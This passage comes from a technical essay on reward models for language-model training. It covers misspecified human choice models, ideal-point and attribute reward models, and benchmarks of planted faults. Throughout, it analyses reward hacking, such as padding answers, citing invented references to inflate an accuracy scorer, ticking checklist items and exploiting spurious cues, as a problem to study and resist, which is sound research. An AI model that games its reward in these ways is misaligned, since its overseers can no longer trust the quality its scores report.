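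Mathematicians have studied this problem mostly in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far behaviour can depart from several standard models before the inferences fail. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

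*Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates the danger of a wrong model of how people choose with a person on a grid who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because they haven't noticed a better one further off. A system that assumes the person sees everything and mostly chooses well infers that the nearby reward is almost as good. In simulations with several kinds of irrationality, assuming the wrong kind harmed reward learning far more than the irrationality itself did. A system that correctly modeled the irrationality could sometimes learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

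This evidence also counts against keeping the standard model. The wrong assumption in those simulations was the default one, that people choose better options more often and make random mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model applies the same assumption to pairs. Developers who use it to avoid psychology are therefore still relying on a theory of how people choose, and that theory may be worse than the one they avoided.

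*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. But in experiments with several biases and environments, and in an analysis of real human behaviour, the reward error consistently fell as the assumed model came closer to what people did. These results suggest that ordinary errors are less harmful than the worst case described by the proof.

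This is encouraging for the prediction test, where the typical error matters most, but less so for the optimisation test, where rare large errors matter more. The experiments also inferred rewards from people's actions, not from comparisons of written answers.

Some remedies require little theory, such as allowing for a share of careless answers, as Thomas and colleagues did with online gamblers, or using a curve that gives extreme disagreements little weight, as in KTO. Knox and colleagues ran a more direct check by teaching people a known reward and then testing whether the model could recover it. A developer could do something similar for text by asking raters to apply a fixed marking scheme. Success would show that the model can recover a scheme from raters' answers, but not that it describes how they choose when they follow their own taste.

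## Do attribute and ideal-point reward models generalise better or resist reward hacking?

Preference mapping links scores for a food's attributes to how much people like it overall. A model can do the same for written answers, using named attributes such as accuracy, friendliness and length. These attributes are the nearest equivalent to the sugar in a cup of tea, which a developer can measure, because written answers have no comparable physical quantity.

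Suppose readers' liking for answers to a question about descaling a kettle follows

liking = accuracy − (length − 2)²

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 10 and length in hundreds of words. An answer with an accuracy of 8 that runs to 300 words scores 7. Padding it to 500 words lowers the score to −1, so a system in training has no reason to ramble.

### Who scores the attributes?

In food research, a panel of trained tasters scores the attributes. No panel could keep up with a system that writes thousands of answers an hour during training, so a language model or a smaller classifier has to score them instead. The reward model therefore still contains a black box at f, the step from the text to what a reader perceives.

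Suppose the accuracy scorer adds a point for every reference an answer cites, without checking that the reference exists. A 300-word answer with a true accuracy of 5 should score 4, but with four invented references it scores 8, beating the honest answer's 7. This happens even though the curve for length is exactly right. Panels make mistakes too, but researchers can measure them by showing panels the same answer twice or including answers of known quality. If the panel judges only the finished system, the system cannot have been trained to exploit the panel's mistakes.

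Adding attribute scores does seem to help with prediction. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave ten language models the usual task of picking the answer that people preferred, using a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. On text alone, every model scored below 0.74 on a measure of ranking accuracy (the area under the ROC curve) where guessing scores 0.5. They then added four attributes that software can compute: the answer's length, whether it is a refusal, how toxic it is, and how similar it is to the prompt. All ten models improved, and the best reached 0.84. The score has the form

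r = w·h + φ·a + (interactions between h and a)

where h is the network's internal representation of the text, a holds the four attributes, and w and φ are learned weights.

This hybrid model keeps the network's own term, w·h, so a system can probably still exploit anything it could exploit in the network. The attribute term also gives each attribute a single weight, which makes it a "more is better" model like the vector model of liking. If φ is positive for length, that term keeps rising as the answer grows, unless the interactions cancel the increase. The four attributes are sensible, but the experiment tested whether they improve predictions, not whether readers' liking depends on them in this way.

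### Rubrics

A rubric is a checklist of attributes written for a particular request. A language model answers each question on it, such as "Does the answer say to rinse the kettle afterwards?", and the reward depends on how many answers are yes. Specific questions are easier to check than overall quality, and a person can read the list and see what is missing.

Ban and colleagues' checklists for generated images produced most of the improvement that voters noticed. The team's fault detectors worked as penalties but backfired when images earned points for satisfying them.

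Whether checklist items add credit to a preference score or only remove it can change which answer wins. Suppose a dull answer has a preference score of 0.2 and satisfies three items, while a good one has a score of 1.5 and satisfies one. If each item earns a point, the dull answer wins by 3.2 to 2.5, and a system can do well by mentioning every item on the list and neglecting everything else. If items only remove credit for serious faults, and neither answer has one, the good answer wins by 1.5 to 0.2. A system can still fool the grader, but removing credit limits what it can gain by doing so.

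Developers also give rubrics to human raters, but Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) argue in *PAL* that a strict rubric collects opinions about its criteria instead of the raters' own preferences. In one large set of image comparisons, different people disagreed on only 701 of 12,487 pairs. A popular dataset of text summaries includes only raters who agreed with the researchers often enough. A reward model fitted to such data can predict held-out answers well while capturing little about how readers differ.

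### PAL and personal ideal points

Chen and colleagues designed PAL (short for pluralistic alignment) to represent those differences. It is the most direct use of Coombs's ideal points in reward modelling. An existing language model first turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, and a small network f maps that list to a point in a space that all users share. Each user i also has an ideal point a_i, and the score is

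r_i(x) = −‖f(x) − f(a_i)‖²

so the user should prefer whichever answer lies closer to their ideal. To avoid learning every ideal point from scratch, PAL makes each one a weighted average of a few prototypes:

a_i = Σ w_ik p_k

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The network and the prototypes stay fixed, so with five prototypes a developer has to estimate only four numbers for a new user.

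Chen and colleagues tested PAL on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often each model picked the summary the person preferred.

| Model | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| PAL, 1 prototype | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| PAL, 5 prototypes | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| PAL, 10 prototypes | 59.5% | 59.2% |
| Earlier personalised model | 61.7% | 60.7% |

PAL was slightly less accurate but far smaller. It trained 594,000 parameters on top of a fixed text encoder with about 105 million, while the earlier method required fine-tuning a model with 6 billion. The ideal points contributed very little, since going from one prototype to five added less than half a point. For new users, PAL averaged the prototypes and used none of those users' data, so that column measures how well a typical preference fits them.

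*PAL* (Chen et al., 2025), the published version of the study, reports much better results on the same kind of summaries, with accuracy 1.7% higher than the previous best method for known users and 36% higher for new ones, using a hundredth of the parameters (a twentieth, according to the project page). These results are hard to reconcile with the 2024 table. A 36% improvement on the earlier model's 60.7% would mean an accuracy of about 82%, so the published comparison presumably uses a different baseline or a different test for new users.

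PAL works much better when people's tastes clearly differ. In the 2024 experiments, Chen and colleagues simulated users who each had one interest, such as art or mathematics, and who agreed only with statements that matched it. Accuracy approached 100% once PAL had as many prototypes as there were interests. In another test, they added colour filters to images and gave two simulated groups opposite tastes in filters. PAL reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a model that gave everyone the same score. These tests show PAL can find groups when they exist, but with too few comparisons per user, extra prototypes made predictions worse.

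Real users probably differ more than the summary data suggest. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs answers of equal general quality, only one of which suits a particular user's needs, and human evaluators checked both properties. Leading reward models struggled on this benchmark. A fair test of ideal points for text would need data of this kind.

### How much does the ideal point constrain?

In the sugar experiments, the ideal-point formula ruled out many patterns of liking because the horizontal axis was something researchers could measure. In PAL, the network chooses the axes. Take any score s(x) that never exceeds some maximum C. If the network places each answer at a distance of √(C − s(x)) from the ideal point, then

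−distance² = s(x) − C

which ranks every pair exactly as s does. With one user and a flexible enough network, the ideal-point model can therefore reproduce any reward model, including one in which longer is always better. The theory limits the predictions only because many users share one space and a few prototypes. It doesn't tell a developer what happens to liking when an answer gets longer or friendlier than anything in the data.

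Small changes to the formula can remove even the single peak. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) compares its own method with a version of PAL that scores answers by the dot product of their coordinates and the ideal point's, instead of by distance. Suppose the ideal amount of some attribute is 1. Answers with amounts of 1, 2 and 10 score 0, −1 and −81 by negative squared distance, but 1, 2 and 10 by dot product. Unless every point has the same length, the dot product gives the vector model, and a system trained against it would increase the attribute as far as it could. One of PAL's own versions also uses the dot product but keeps the peak by fixing the lengths.

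All of these experiments measure prediction. They don't show what happens when a system trains against PAL.

### Sparse, non-negative factors

Two reward models from 2026 have faced that kind of test. Their structure comes from statistics, not from findings about how people judge text.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, built the score from 1,024 learned factors:

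r = Σ θ_k Φ_k

Here θ_k is how strongly factor k is present in an answer, and Φ_k is the factor's weight across all answers. Both are non-negative, and training pushes most of their values towards zero. This is meant to ensure that each answer activates a few meaningful factors and that misleading factors have almost no weight. The model also treats both quantities as uncertain, to avoid being overconfident about noisy labels.

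The factors have no names until someone interprets them. Duan and colleagues used GPT-5 to help interpret some, and identified factor 343 as refusing unsafe requests. People had rejected the answer that activated it most strongly, a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Because nothing in the formula can be negative, that refusal still earned a little reward from the factor (0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.03). In one repeat of the training, the researchers listed factor 823 under both refusing unsafe requests and complying with them.

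After training on 40,000 comparisons with a small language model, the new reward model picked the preferred answer in 74.2% of held-out pairs, against 68.8% for the standard design. On an outside benchmark, RewardBench, it scored 72.5% against 64.5%. The strongest competitor there was InfoRM, which compresses the network's internal state to discard irrelevant information and scored 71.2%. On the same benchmark, the new model trained on 1,000 comparisons matched a standard one trained on 20,000. With a better language model and 400,000 comparisons, the new model's lead over the standard design shrank to two points (79.5% against 77.5%), and InfoRM scored higher than both, at 80.7%.

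Duan and colleagues also checked length bias on pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score dropped from 0.49 to 0.12, but accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, from 33.6%, so the model still got nearly two-thirds of the pairs wrong.

### What happened under optimisation

The team tested optimisation with best-of-n sampling, using up to 405 answers per prompt. The answers chosen by the new model kept a higher quality score than those chosen by the standard model, which showed signs of reward hacking as n increased. However, the quality score came from a larger reward model trained on the same preference dataset, so it could share mistakes with the models being tested.

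The team then used reinforcement learning to train two chatbots against a version of the new reward model, and tested them on eight standard exams. The paper reports average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the untrained chatbots, but its individual results average to gains of 7.5 and 0.2. The first chatbot's score on a trivia test rose from 33% to 72%, which accounts for about two-thirds of its 7.5-point gain. Preference training on 20,000 prompts can hardly teach that many facts, so the chatbot probably learned to give answers in the form that the test accepts. For the second chatbot, four of the five rival methods had a higher average than the new one. Training with the new method raised its score on following instructions from 45% to 52% but lowered its score on a test of common sense from 73% to 61%.

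Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers, one from the trained chatbot and one from the original, without knowing which was which. One expert preferred the trained chatbot 26 times and the original 21 times, which could easily be chance. The other preferred the trained chatbot 25 times and the original 10 times. This is the only human judgement of the trained systems. It suggests that training helped, but it can't show that training against an ordinary reward model would have worked less well, because the experts saw no answers from a chatbot trained that way.

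### Separating causes from correlates

Yang and colleagues had a better measure of quality for part of their experiment, because they trained a system on mathematics problems and counted correct final answers. Their reward model splits the network's internal state into two parts, and only one affects the score. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the split until the second network fails. A third network has to rebuild the original state from both parts, which stops the model from discarding information.

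The next table shows results on five sets of problems that differ from the training data. GoalRM is another method intended to improve the network's internal representation.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Correct answers after training against it |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | | 80.0% |
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| Split representation | 85.6% | 89.6% |

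The split model came first on both tests, but after training it led GoalRM by only about one point. InfoRM ranked pairs almost as accurately as the standard model, yet the system trained against it lost 30 points while its reward kept rising. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, InfoRM left a chatbot's average exam score almost unchanged. A method's resistance to hacking in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it will resist hacking in another, even when its accuracy looks similar in both.

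Yang and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-Max to judge open-ended conversation. On unfamiliar prompts, the system trained with the split model won 51% of comparisons against the one trained with a standard reward model and lost 16%. Against GoalRM, it won 32% and lost 18%.

They also planted a misleading cue in the training data by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Training on data with the cue, rather than on clean data, lowered the standard model's accuracy by 11.4 points and the split model's by 1.7.

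That is a large improvement, but the causal theory doesn't fully explain it. The phrase predicted preferences in the training data, so a procedure that removes everything predictive from the "irrelevant" part should push the phrase into the part that determines the score. Something else must have reduced the phrase's influence, perhaps the limit on how much information the score-determining part can hold. Researchers can't tell from preference data alone whether people liked an answer because of a feature or whether the feature just happened to appear in answers they liked. To find out, they can change only that feature and ask people again.

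Oprea and Bâra added length to their reward model as useful information, while Yang and colleagues treated it as a nuisance, and both improved their predictions. If readers have an ideal length, both approaches are partly right. Length affects how much readers like a response, but a reward model that assumes the effect is linear will misjudge responses longer than the ideal.

### A benchmark of planted faults

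*HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) tested how well ordinary reward models notice faults that a system might learn to exploit. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of answers, about two-thirds of them on law, policy and compliance. For these legal and policy pairs, two lawyers prepared good answers, and a language model rewrote each one with a single fault, such as invented authority, broken reasoning or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students checked the results. The remaining pairs come from an older benchmark and include answers to a slightly different question.

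The table shows how often each of eight publicly available reward models scored the good answer higher in the test pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Parameters | All pairs | Off-topic answers | Missing caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 67.5% | 52.2% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 70.0% | 52.2% | 74.3% |
| GRM | 3 billion | 74.1% | 88.9% | 21.4% |
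| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3 billion | 82.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% | 47.3% | 57.1% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 84.1% | 92.0% | 62.9% |
| FsfairX | 8 billion | 71.8% | 53.5% | 40.0% |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 79.9% | 66.8% | 77.1% |

Larger models don't consistently do better. The largest model did worse than models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Within the InternLM2 family, though, the larger model was 10 points better, so differences in training data and methods may hide some of the benefit of size. The weaknesses also vary. GRM was very good at spotting off-topic answers, but in almost four out of five pairs it gave a higher score to the answer with its caveats removed.

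Liu and colleagues then tried to repair the models without retraining them. Each model's score is a weighted sum of its final internal state, w·h. For each type of fault that a model handled badly, they took the pairs it got wrong and found the average direction in which the faulty answer's state differed from the good one's. They then subtracted the part of w that lies along those directions:

w_new = w − αPw

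where P picks out that part and α sets the strength of the correction. If w is (3, 4) and the faults lie along the second axis, α = 1 gives (3, 0), and the model ignores them. Accuracy on the targeted faults rose by 15 to 36 points, while accuracy on the others changed by less than 5.

For all eight models, the best α on a separate set of pairs was above 1, and for RM-Mistral it was 2.5. At that strength, a feature that used to raise the score by one point lowers it by 1.5 points. A system trained on the repaired model's scores might then earn more reward by doing the opposite, for instance by adding unnecessary caveats. The benchmark can't rule this out, because it contains planted faults rather than outputs from a system trained against the repaired model. A reward model with an ideal number of caveats would penalise both too few and too many, provided that the number was right.

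### Why a restricted model may leave less to exploit

There is also a mathematical argument that structure should reduce exploitable errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compares a model that gives each answer one score with a more general model that estimates every pair separately. Only the more general model can represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

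Suppose there are K answers to a prompt and people judge each pair n times. The general model estimates the preference between two answers from those n judgements alone. The scalar model estimates an answer's score from its comparisons with all K − 1 others, so it pools much more data. In the example, the true probability of preferring answer i to answer j is ½ + r_i − r_j. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error is then at most

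general model: √(log(2M/δ) / 2n)

scalar model: √(2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / nK²)

where M = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. The first limit is larger by a factor that grows roughly as √K. With 100 answers, 100 judgements per pair and δ = 0.05, the limits are 0.25 and 0.04. With four answers they are 0.17 and 0.14, so pooling hardly helps.

These are upper limits on the errors, and the actual errors may be closer together. The argument also assumes that the restriction is true. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. The scalar model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so it is wrong by 20 percentage points however many judgements it is trained on. The upper limit on the general model's error falls below 20 points after about 60 judgements per pair.

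Nearly all reward models already give each answer a single score, so the example supports current practice more than anything new. But the same reasoning applies to stronger theories. If liking depended on three attributes, each with an ideal amount and a weight, a developer would need to estimate about six numbers, however many answers there were. A judgement about one answer would then help the developer estimate how much people like all the others. If the theory left out a fourth attribute that readers care about, more data wouldn't correct the omission, and a system could sacrifice that attribute without losing reward.

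### The missing experiment

None of the text reward models described here takes its form from experiments on how readers judge text, and none of these results tests such a model as a training target. PAL comes closest because ideal points have long been used to model food preferences, but it applies them in a space learned by a neural network. Sparse factors and split representations are general statistical assumptions. They may be good ones, but the evidence for them comes from the same kind of benchmark that developers use to compare black-box models.

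Length would be a practical attribute to start with, because it is one of the few attributes of text that researchers can measure exactly. They could write each answer at five lengths, from 50 words to 800, ask readers how much they like each version, and check whether the curve relating length to liking holds for new questions and readers. They could then fix that curve in a reward model, train one system against it and another against an ordinary reward model, and have people compare the two systems' answers.

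Formenti and colleagues offer a way to make such a test harder. They trained five preference models on separate data, then two language models to generate pairs of answers, with one trained to maximise the five models' disagreement. Disagreement was a useful warning of error on ordinary held-out pairs, where the five models' average prediction was wrong 24% of the time overall and 41% of the time in the tenth of pairs where they disagreed most. After the language models were trained, the share of generated pairs that both triggered this warning and exposed an error, as judged by another language model, rose from 4.4% to 9.6%, although errors became less common overall.

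Researchers could use a similar search to find pairs of answers that a structured model and a black box rank in opposite orders, then ask readers which ranking is right. Maximum differentiation competitions compare models of image quality in much the same way.
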